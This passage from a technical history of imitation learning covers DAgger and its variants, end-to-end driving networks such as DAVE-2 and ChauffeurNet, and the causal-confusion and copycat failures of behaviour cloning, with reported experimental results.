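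- The expert can label every situation the learner reaches.

For a low cost, ε_N must also be small, so at least one of the available policies has to match the expert well across all the situations collected. As Bagnell put it, either the learning problem becomes too hard to solve with a small error, or one of the policies imitates the expert well over the whole task.

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover networks like ALVINN. Bagnell acknowledged that formal results existed only for simpler methods such as linear predictors, but reported that DAgger often worked well without formal guarantees.

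### Two games and a handwriting test

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a person demonstrated the steering with a joystick. The policy updated the steering five times a second, using a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples.

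Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were all very similar. Bagnell put its failures at three to four per lap. He ruled out memorisation, because the error on recordings kept out of training was close to the training error, and he ruled out too simple a model, because a weighted sum was adequate for this track. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The theorem's number of rounds grows with T, which is about 1,000 for a single lap, so DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the worst-case theory would suggest.

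In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The policy chose which of four buttons to press, using 27,152 yes-or-no features that described the picture and recent events. Behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger collected examples from that position, and the policy learned to get Mario free.

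The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled 2,980 units on average when the expert gave up control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggested that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario when he got stuck during training and led to more varied examples. But keeping the expert in control for longer slowed the learning.

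The handwriting test used about 6,600 words, which the program read one letter at a time. A program that treated each letter separately got 82 percent of the letters right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6 percent. DAgger used the program's own guesses as that input and reached 85.5 percent. The theory would predict a small gain here, because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, whereas a steering error changes the whole view.

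### A drone in a forest

The games posed no physical risks and few practical difficulties. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues then used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly between trees with one cheap camera (*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, 2012). The drone flew forwards at a fixed speed while the policy moved it left or right.

A human pilot avoided trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees to the side. The first policy made mistakes that brought the drone closer to a tree than the pilot had ever flown it, and avoiding the tree then required a hard turn that was not in the demonstrations. In an indoor test with artificial trees, the drone avoided every obstacle without the pilot intervening after three rounds of DAgger.

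In a thick wood with about one tree in every 3-by-3-metre area, the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second and averaged 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the pilot. Performance fell slightly after the second round and improved after the third. The theorem allows for this because it guarantees only that one of the policies will be good. Over all the outdoor flights, the drone covered 3.4 kilometres and passed more than 680 trees.

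### People label badly when they are not in control

After the first round, the pilot had to move the joystick while the drone followed its own policy. The pilot could easily choose left or right but struggled to judge how far to turn without seeing the effect, and often turned too much. The pilot also reacted late when the drone moved unexpectedly. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen showing roughly where the pilot's command would have taken the drone. They also let the pilot label the video afterwards, at a third of real speed.

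In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), Laskey, Chuck and colleagues found that the difficulty of labelling could outweigh DAgger's advantage. Ten people each trained a robot arm to push one object away from a group, both by operating the arm and, for DAgger, by labelling its movements afterwards, which they struggled to do. After 60 training runs, the policies succeeded 60 percent of the time with ordinary demonstrations and 40 percent with DAgger. The difference was statistically significant, but this was a small pilot study of one task.

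According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022), people may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions because they act partly on what they remember.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) responded by letting the person take full control at any time. The policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The person then steers back to safety without interruption, and only this part of the drive enters the training data. In ordinary DAgger, the person's commands either have no effect or take effect at random moments, which can feel like a delay in the steering and provoke overcorrections.

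They tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method began with the same 10,000 examples and added up to 2,000 in each of five further rounds. The test of each policy covered roughly a kilometre:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warned that they had too little test data for firm conclusions. The two kinds of DAgger differed by one collision and one road departure. In their simulator, though, DAgger also became unstable in later rounds, when the human driver had less control, while HG-DAgger did not. They suspected that the driver's labels had become worse.

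### Danger and the cost of an expert

DAgger has to put a partly trained policy in control, and some of the situations it needs data from are accidents. In *DART*'s tests on simulated robots, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 percent less reward than the supervisor. In the forest flights, the pilot took over or forced a landing when a crash was imminent, so the data covered only the safer part of the situations the policy would have encountered. DAgger's guarantee still holds in that case if some policy can learn to stay within the safer part.

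HG-DAgger also relies on a person to prevent accidents. Kelly and colleagues noted that it is therefore unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly. As a possible aid, they trained several networks and measured how much the networks' outputs differed. They set a warning threshold based on how much the outputs differed when people had taken over. In simulation, runs that started below the threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than runs that started above it. The warning threshold served a similar purpose to Pomerleau's reliability measures.

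DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time, because the expert must give the correct action for every situation it records. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) tried to reduce both the danger and the number of queries to the expert with SafeDAgger. A second network predicts whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over, and only these situations go into the training data.

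The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three others for testing. The expert was a program with access to the exact positions of the cars and the road, while the policy received only camera images. After three rounds, the policy trained with SafeDAgger drove the test tracks without leaving the road or hitting other cars. It improved much faster than a policy trained with ordinary DAgger. Even a policy trained by behaviour cloning drove perfectly when the second network could hand control to the expert, which it did 7 percent of the time without traffic and 11 percent with traffic.

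A program can take over instantly and never gets tired, so these results would be harder to achieve with a human expert. The second network could also miss some mistakes because its input came from the last image-processing layer of the driving network. If that layer had discarded the lane lines, the second network could not use them to detect an error. Later variants such as *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requested help based on how novel and risky a situation was, and limited the number of requests.

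### When no available policy fits the expert

More rounds of DAgger cannot help if the policy lacks information it needs, because no setting of its weights can then reliably produce the right action. In the forest, the drone sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. A pilot could remember the tree, but the policy had only the current image and a few measurements of recent movement. Obstacles outside the camera's view caused 29 percent of the failures in the more open test area.

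A simple policy may also be unable to combine normal driving with complicated recoveries. When the robot arm in the study by Laskey and colleagues pushed objects into an awkward position, getting them out required movements that normal demonstrations never needed. DAgger gives every example equal weight, so these cases keep influencing training even after the policy stops causing them. Laskey and colleagues proved that for some tasks, ordinary demonstrations eventually lead to the best available policy, while DAgger may settle on a worse one. This is consistent with the DAgger theorem, which guarantees performance only relative to the best single policy on the data DAgger collected.

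DAgger can also help when the policy is too simple to match the expert. In 100 simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, Laskey and colleagues found that such a policy did better with DAgger than with ordinary demonstrations, although neither method reached the expert's score. With flexible decision trees, both methods matched the expert after the same amount of data. If a flexible policy makes almost no errors in the situations the expert encounters, it rarely leaves them, so DAgger has little to correct. Such accuracy requires enough demonstrations and a world small enough for them to cover.

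Researchers are still working on the case where no available policy can match the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) examines which starting situations an interactive learner should practise from in that case.

Even with a flexible policy and an expert who was always available, DAgger would not be guaranteed to outperform behaviour cloning on every task. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), it cannot do better than behaviour cloning in the worst case. After an irreversible mistake, the expert's advice about what to do next has no value.

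### Guessing the learner's situations or observing them

Bagnell credited Pomerleau with recognising early how imitation differs from ordinary supervised learning. Pomerleau's shifted images, like DAgger, provide examples of recovery, but Pomerleau had to guess where the network's mistakes would take the van. DAgger runs each policy and records where it goes, so if a policy tends to drift left on right-hand bends, the training data will include examples of that drift.

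Some of these situations would be hard to predict. For example, shifting a camera image sideways would not show Mario pressed against an obstacle or a drone much too close to a tree. DAgger also records real images, so it doesn't require assuming the ground is flat or filling in missing pixels. The expert supplies the correct action directly, whereas Pomerleau's formulas worked only for steering back to a path.

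Shifted images had a large practical advantage, however, because the van never had to leave its lane during training. If a designer knows which errors are likely and can calculate the right response, generating artificial examples is safer and easier than letting the policy make the errors.

### A shortcut survives until the cue fails

DAgger addresses the distribution shift that a policy's own actions cause. It reveals a spurious cue only if the learner reaches situations in which the cue fails. DAgger's effect would have differed across the three faults that Pomerleau documented.

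DAgger would probably have exposed the smear in the shifted images at once, because its first round of driving would have recorded the network's mistakes on real images along with the driver's corrections. But no one would have noticed the network's reliance on the ditch until someone turned the vehicle around.

If applied to the network that steered by grass, DAgger would have corrected its swerves near other cars. But beside an unbroken strip of grass, the driver's steering labels would mostly have matched the network's output, so retraining on those examples would have done little to make it use the lane lines instead.

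At the bridge, the driver would have steered differently from the network. But ordinary DAgger might have collected too few bridge images to outweigh the many in which the grass was a good guide. SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger would have increased the proportion of bridge images, since they keep mainly the situations in which the policy needs correction. No version of DAgger would have recorded the failure if the training route had no bridges or guardrails, because the network would not have failed there.

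## 2016–2018: Deep driving networks trained with artificial errors

ALVINN had learned each road from a few minutes of driving. In 2016, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a steering network on 72 hours of driving, and in 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, trained one on about 60 days. More data is more likely to include bridges, guardrails and snow, but both teams still added artificial errors to the recordings because even that much good driving contained too few examples of recovering from mistakes.

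### A small truck among obstacles

NVIDIA's project grew out of DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), a radio-controlled truck 50 centimetres long, funded by the US military's research agency. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* describes how LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained it "end to end", meaning that a single network learned to turn camera pixels into steering commands. On 17 days in the winter of 2003–2004, a person wearing video goggles drove the truck around parks, backyards and building sites, going straight until an obstacle was close and then steering around it. The recordings lasted 2.4 hours and contained about 127,000 pairs of images from two cameras.

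DAVE used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter that detects a tree trunk on the left can also detect one on the right, without separate weights for each position. Each camera image had nine times as many pixels as ALVINN's, but the network needed only about 72,000 weights.

On recordings kept out of training, the network's choice between left, straight and right differed from the driver's 35.8 percent of the time. LeCun and colleagues explained that this figure was too pessimistic because the truck could often pass an obstacle on either side, and because a turn that began slightly earlier or later than the driver's also counted as an error. After comparing the network's steering angles with the driver's over 8,000 images, they judged that the truck would have failed to avoid very few obstacles. This comparison was open-loop,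 so it did not test how the truck would drive with the network steering. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) later put DAVE's average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex surroundings, or ten seconds of driving at its typical speed.

The network received images from only one moment. Several successive images would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect, but they would also have shown how sharply the truck was already turning. A driver's steering changes slowly, so the current turn predicts the next steering angle very well. LeCun and colleagues expected a network with that information to repeat the current turn whatever was ahead, so that the truck "would simply turn in circles".

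Despite the crashes, DAVE's success contributed to the US government's decision to launch a larger programme on learning for ground robots, according to NYU, where LeCun worked.

### DAVE-2 and its side cameras

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA built DAVE-2 to steer a full-sized car on public roads. Their 72 hours of recordings came mostly from New Jersey and covered highways, residential streets, tunnels and unpaved roads, by day and night, in sunshine, fog, rain and snow. The network had about 250,000 weights and a single output, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. They used 1/r because it is zero on a straight road, where r would be infinite.

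The team kept only recordings in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra images of bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. ALVINN's software had created examples of recovery by shifting each image sideways and filling in the missing ground. DAVE-2 could record some of these views directly because its recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras captured the road roughly as the centre camera would have from a car further to one side.

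Two extra cameras gave only two fixed shifts and no rotations. To produce other shifts and any rotations, a program altered the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. It chose the shifts and rotations at random, with a standard deviation twice what the team had measured in human drivers. The team paired each altered image with the steering command that would return the car to the right position and direction in two seconds. Pomerleau had used a similar time but had aimed only for the right position.

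The alterations distorted cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that this was not a big problem for training, but they reported no comparison to test this. One would have been useful, given the smear in ALVINN's shifted images. They displayed the outputs of the network's first two layers for two images. The outline of an unpaved road was clearly visible, while a picture of a forest produced mostly noise. The network had evidently learned to detect roads from steering angles alone. But a network can detect the road and still steer partly by something else, as ALVINN did beside the ditch.

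### What 98 percent autonomy hides

Before each road test, the team ran the network in a simulator made from about three hours of recorded video. After every steering command, a program calculated where the car would be and altered the next recorded image to match. If the car was more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the program counted an intervention and put it back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and calculated

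autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds, for example, give an autonomy of 90 percent.

In road tests, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time on a typical drive between two New Jersey towns. It also drove 10 miles of a multi-lane highway without an intervention, about half the length of ALVINN's longest run.

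If each intervention takes six seconds, a score of 98 percent means one intervention every five minutes, and even 99.9 percent means one every 100 minutes. The score also counts a slow drift over an empty shoulder the same as a swerve towards an oncoming lorry. The road figure left out lane changes and turns from one road onto another, and a route with long easy stretches would raise it without any improvement in the network. RALPH had also steered for 98 percent of its route in 1995, measured by distance.

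Because the simulator reset the car once it was one metre off course, it never showed what the network would do after a larger error. It also made its images with the same method used to alter the training images. A network that had learned to steer by the distortions this method produced could therefore have done well in the simulator and badly on the road, where those distortions were absent.

NVIDIA continued the work under the name PilotNet. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the network eventually became a major component of a system that could drive long distances without human intervention, although production systems were far more complex and had safety backups.

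### Disturbing the expert

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) reported that policies trained with side cameras, in an arrangement like NVIDIA's, were "not sufficiently robust". The researchers therefore recorded some drives while a program added noise to the expert's steering. They trained the policy on the expert's corrections and left out the noise.

*DART*, the noise-injection method from 2017, was an attempt to choose the right amount of noise. The disturbances should resemble the trained policy's own mistakes, so that the expert shows how to recover from those. But nobody knows what mistakes the policy will make until it has been trained, and training requires the demonstrations. DART approaches the answer in rounds:

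1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the computer trains a first policy on them.
2. The computer measures how far this policy's actions differ from the expert's in recorded situations.
3. It sets the noise to match those differences, usually scaled up because the policy will make larger errors in unfamiliar situations.
4. The expert gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the computer retrains the policy on all of them.

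For a single steering command, the rule for the noise's standard deviation σ amounts to

σ² = c × average of (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

where π(oᵢ) is the policy's steering, aᵢ is the expert's, and c is a scaling factor that the researchers choose. If the typical difference is 2 degrees and c is 3, σ is about 3.5 degrees.

Four people tested the method by teaching a robot arm to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle at the back of a cupboard. The robot succeeded 49 percent of the time after ordinary demonstrations, 79 percent with noise at c = 3 and 72 percent at c = 6. The larger noise may have been too hard for people to correct well. On simulated walking robots, noise not fitted to the policy's errors worked poorly and led to unsafe movements.

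DART drew new noise at every step, so successive disturbances partly cancelled out, whereas the errors of a policy that always steers slightly too far left add up. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* came closer to such errors by using noise that changed slowly and made the car drift to one side. Tampuu and colleagues warn that such noise might be too dangerous outside a simulator.

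### ChauffeurNet's redrawn roads

Waymo's researchers avoided the danger by adding errors after the drive, as Pomerleau had done. They could make much larger changes than he could because their network, ChauffeurNet, never received a camera image. Other software first located the road, traffic lights and nearby vehicles. A program then drew them from above in a picture covering 80 by 80 metres, with each vehicle shown as a plain box. The network used this picture and an intended route to produce ten points for the car to follow over the next two seconds.

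To show the car in a different position, the program only had to redraw the picture, without inventing missing ground or making trees appear to lean. The picture contained no grass, so the network could not learn to use grass to steer. As with RALPH, engineers had decided in advance which features mattered.

The training set for *ChauffeurNet* contained about 26 million or 30 million examples (the paper gives both figures) from about 60 days of continuous driving, 20 times as much as DAVE-2 had. A network trained to imitate this driving could follow lanes and stop for signs and red lights. But it often hit a parked car on a narrow street or got stuck behind it, and it could not recover when started off-centre in the lane. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) gave an explanation similar to Pomerleau's, that expert drivers do not climb kerbs or nearly hit other cars to show a network how to recover.

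The program therefore altered some of the recorded paths. It kept the start and end of each path, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, rotated the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the three positions. Pomerleau's thesis had used similar shifts but rotations of only six degrees. The program discarded paths that curved too sharply for a car to follow. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network would not learn to weave.

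### Penalties for crashing

Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers kept these on purpose and added terms to the training error that penalised such driving. The collision term was

L = (1 / WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels. B(x, y) is the network's estimated probability that its own car will cover pixel (x, y) at a future moment, and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a pixel inside a parked car, that pixel adds 0.8 to the sum, and a pixel of empty road adds nothing. A similar term penalised any overlap with ground outside the road.

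These terms would have had little effect with the original recordings, because the expert drivers had no collisions. A network that copied them closely would soon have had a collision term near zero, leaving little for back-propagation to correct. The altered paths, however, kept producing collisions throughout training.

But the imitation part of the error still rewarded the network for following the same bad paths. The researchers tried two ways around this conflict. One halved the weight of imitation in every example. The other, which they called imitation dropout, ignored imitation in a random half of the examples, so that only the added terms counted.

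### Five versions compared

The researchers trained five versions of the network and let each one drive in a simulator. The table, based on the results in *ChauffeurNet*, shows how many of 20 scenarios of each kind a version handled correctly:

| Version | Passed a parked car | Recovered from a bad position | Slowed for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| With altered paths | 11 | 10 | 19 |
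| With altered paths and penalties | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| The same, with half weight on imitation | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | 18 | 20 | 17 |

Training with altered paths alone let the car recover in half of the scenarios, up from none, mainly those with a lower starting speed. Adding the penalties while keeping imitation at full weight brought no visible gain. Collisions with the parked car fell from 11 to 8, but in so small a test that could easily be chance. They fell sharply only with imitation dropout. That version still hit the parked car twice, though in the hardest scenarios the car approached so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided a collision. It also did slightly worse behind a slow car, because it sometimes tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

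Every version with penalties also had altered paths, so the table cannot show the effect of the penalties alone. The researchers' argument implies that this effect would have been small.

The basic version had beaten the full one on ordinary recordings, but it predicted altered paths less accurately than the version trained on them. An open-loop test could therefore reveal the weakness if it included views from bad positions. This fits what Codevilla and colleagues found with sideways-facing cameras in the same year.

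Waymo's team then had the full version drive a minivan on a private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. They published videos of these drives but no success rates.

### Hiding the car's own past

The picture also showed where the car had been during the previous eight seconds, the kind of information that LeCun and colleagues had withheld from DAVE. An expert about to stop at a sign has usually already begun to slow down, so a network could learn to brake only when the past positions showed the car already slowing. On the road, it would never begin to brake, because those positions would come from its own driving.

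To prevent this, the researchers removed the trail from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. In those examples, the network had to use the rest of the picture to predict when to stop. Pomerleau had similarly used random values for ALVINN's road-brightness input, but only early in training.

All five versions in the table had this protection, including the one that used imitation only, so the size of its benefit is unknown. A network without the protection might have driven worse than the one in the first row.

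The researchers directly tested whether the full version responded to the right features. They ran 20 scenarios with a stop sign in the picture, then again with the sign removed, and did the same with other vehicles. The car behaved correctly in every case. This is stronger evidence than pictures of a network's inner layers because only one feature changed between runs, but it covers only the features the researchers thought to remove.

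### What sixty days of driving could not supply

The main gain from larger data sets was that a single network could handle more kinds of roads and weather. Pomerleau had preferred to train separate networks for different roads and conditions, while one DAVE-2 network could drive on highways and local roads in sun, cloud and rain. However, NVIDIA had changed the network, the data and the cameras together, so its results do not show how much of this gain came from the data.

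ChauffeurNet's basic version is better evidence of the limits of scale, because it learned from the full 60 days of driving and still failed all 20 recovery scenarios. In theory, enough demonstrations can close this gap if the network can match the expert perfectly. Waymo's result suggests that 60 days was far too little, but the team did not compare different amounts of data, so it is unknown whether 600 days would have come close.

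ChauffeurNet also could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, and the researchers expected to need more examples of them. For merging and other situations in which drivers react to each other, they expected to need practice in a simulator, perhaps with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good results. Waymo kept its existing planner, which combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (2022), Du, Acerbo and colleagues still described imitation planners that eventually stopped improving with more data. They also objected that methods like NVIDIA's and Waymo's depend on engineers' experience to choose the artificial errors before training, which had also been a limitation of ALVINN's shifted images.

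More recordings would not have discouraged the network from copying the car's past motion either. A car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down, whatever the road or weather, so each additional hour of expert driving would have reinforced this pattern. More data can help when the cue is something like a grass verge, because a larger data set includes more places where a barrier replaces the verge.

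## 2019–2021: Networks that copy the driver's last action

Extra information can make an imitator drive worse. LeCun and colleagues had expected this and withheld earlier images from DAVE, and Waymo's researchers guarded against it by hiding the car's past path in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) offered a general explanation in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. An imitator can mistake something that accompanies or results from the expert's action for the cause of that action.

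### A brake light on the dashboard

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (2019) presents a thought experiment in which a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the recordings, but one receives images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking well on the recordings. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, this network never starts braking, even when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

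The brake light is a good predictor of braking because the driver brakes for many images in a row. The rule that the driver brakes only when the light is on fails just on the first image of each stop, where the driver is braking but the light is still off.

De Haan and colleagues drew the situation as a causal graph. The driver's action depends on some things in the current view, such as a pedestrian, and not on others, such as the dashboard light. But the current view depends on the moment before, including what the driver did then. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, the light is now on, the pedestrian is still there and the driver is still braking. The light and the braking therefore occur together in the recordings, although the light has no effect on the driver. Once the network is driving, its own actions switch the light on and off, so the light no longer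 indicates what a good driver would do, although the pedestrian still does.

An experimenter could separate the two cues by switching the light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes. Recordings alone may not be enough, as de Haan and colleagues showed with MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The expert's action depended on the car's position and speed, one of which carried 0.38 bits of information about the action and the other 0.71. The previous action had no influence but carried 0.65 bits. A standard statistical method for finding causes measures how much information each input adds to what is already known from the previous moment. All three added less than 0.03 bits, because the previous moment almost completely determines the car's new position and speed, so the method would have identified none of them as a cause.

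### Adding the last action on purpose

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the expert's previous action as an extra input, which should have been harmless. They used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot named Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations without this input.

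All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Without the previous action as an input, their scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, showing the previous action as a number on the screen reduced the error on recorded games but also lowered the score in play.

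An experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V had shown the same pattern. A network that received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance of the other network, with more than twice as many interventions and nearly twice as many collisions.

### Searching for the true causes

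If an observation has n separate features, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Three features, such as a pedestrian, a lane line and a brake light, give eight graphs. Thirty features give about a billion, far too many to train a policy for each. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network. For each example, they set a random selection of features to zero and gave the network the mask, a list of which features remained. After training, the network could act as any of the 2ⁿ policies, depending on the mask.

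They chose among the masks in two ways:

- **Trial runs.** The policy performs the task with one mask after another, and the computer records each total reward. It then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. If runs that use the brake light score 40 points lower on average, the search soon favours masks that hide it. With 30 features, this requires estimating about 30 numbers instead of testing a billion masks.
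- **Expert queries.** The computer finds situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and keeps the mask that agrees best with the answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, expert queries and trial runs both identified the true causes, and the trial runs took only tens of episodes. DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the three Atari games, expert queries did not help, but trial runs improved the scores in all of them.

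The method requires features that are already separate, but a camera image is not divided into pedestrians and brake lights. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Trial runs also require letting bad policies act, which is acceptable in Pong but not in traffic. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the method only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

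### A stopped car that stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) found a similar fault in a network tested in CARLA, a much more realistic simulator. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It learned by imitating a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian.

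Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes, which the car drives with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. A trip succeeds only if the car arrives in time without a significant collision. All the training data came from one town, and the tests also used a second town and new weather. After 10 hours of demonstrations, the network completed the following percentages of trips:

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
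|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 24 |

A new town and new weather had little effect on the network's driving on empty streets. It had much more trouble with other road users, even in the town where it had trained.

More data did not solve this. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, and in most conditions the one trained on 10 hours drove best. The additional hours came from the same town and mostly repeated common situations.

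One failure, which Codevilla and colleagues called the inertia problem, became more frequent as the training data grew. A car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped in the next image, so a speed of zero strongly predicts not accelerating. A network that relies on this correlation may stop correctly and then never start again. They counted a case whenever the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

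Removing the speed input would have caused another problem, because a single image does not show whether the car must accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. The researchers kept the input but also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged its image-processing layers to detect things that affect how fast a car should move, such as a clear road or a traffic light. Although some cars still failed to restart after stopping, the success rate in the new town and weather rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic, it rose only from 54 to 56 percent.

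*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reported that, with new weather in the training town, inertia caused the most failures on empty streets. In traffic, the movement of other vehicles could prompt a stalled car to start again.

Chance also had a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They estimated that the success rate could vary by 42 percent in dense traffic and 23 percent on empty streets. Starting with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs reduced these figures to 38 and 4 percent. Of two networks that differed only in these random choices, one often hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. Differences found by training one network of each kind, as in Pomerleau's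 three-network test, could therefore be partly due to chance.

### Right on 95 percent of images

A network can copy the driver's last action without receiving it as an input if it can infer that action from successive images. For example, if two successive images show that the car has not moved, the driver was probably braking. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expected it wherever an expert's successive actions are closely related and the policy can work out earlier actions from its observations. Inertia is a special case in which the network copies the action of standing still.

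An invented example shows why training can favour copying. A recording contains 1,000 images, taken twice a second, and the driver is always either braking or accelerating. The driver changes pedals 50 times, or once every ten seconds on average. One policy always repeats the driver's last action. Another chooses its action from the view of the road but misreads 8 percent of the images, spread evenly over the drive.

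| | Errors on 950 images without a change | Errors on 50 images with a change | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last action | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Watches the road | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The copying policy is right on 95 percent of the images and has a lower error than the policy that watches the road. But it is wrong every time a light turns green, a pedestrian steps out or the car ahead stops. When it drives, it repeats its own last action instead of the driver's, so a car that starts out stopped at a red light never moves. The policy that watches the road reacts immediately to 46 of the 50 events. If its misreadings are independent, it will usually correct a mistake half a second later.

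Recording for longer would not change these percentages, but recording images more often would make copying look even better. At ten images a second, with the same driver, copying would be right 99 percent of the time.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gave a general condition for this. Copying has a lower training error than the policy that drives best whenever the share of images on which copying fails is smaller than that policy's error. In the example, copying fails on 5 percent of images, and the policy that drives best has an error of 8 percent. They acknowledged that the condition is incomplete, because a third policy might copy most of the time, still respond to the road, and have a lower error than either.

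To fix this, they gave more weight to the images where the expert's action changes. They found these images by training a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone and noting where it failed. In the example, counting those 50 images twice would raise the copying policy's error to 100 out of 1,050, or 9.5 percent, above the other's, which would stay at 8 percent. In tests on simulated robots with camera images, the method did better than the earlier remedies they tried. But it would also give extra weight to a driver's sudden mistakes, which was Pomerleau's objection to a similar idea.

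### Hiding the last action from the network

In 2020, Wen and colleagues tried to remove the information that makes copying possible. They tested policies on six simulated robots and gave them joint positions but not speeds, so a single observation was not enough to choose the right action. They first checked whether the imitators were copying by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was about 3 to 40 times smaller for the imitators than for the experts, so the imitators were much more repetitive. Some imitators controlling the simulated half-cheetah robot never started to move.

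Their method has three parts, which learn together:

1. An encoder turns the recent observations into a set of features.
2. A decoder uses those features to predict the expert's current action.
3. An adversary tries to work out the expert's previous action from the same features. Training changes the encoder to make this harder.

If the encoder removed everything about the previous action, it would also remove much of what the decoder needs, since the previous and current actions are usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the current action as an input. If the driver is braking at both moments, the adversary can predict the previous action from the current one alone, so removing that information from the features has no benefit. When the light turns green, the previous action is "brake" and the current one is "accelerate". Features that reveal the earlier braking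 would then help the adversary, so the encoder is trained to leave them out. A further penalty limited the total amount of information in the features.

The method gave higher rewards than ordinary behaviour cloning on all six robots, three of which are shown here:

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | With the adversary | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
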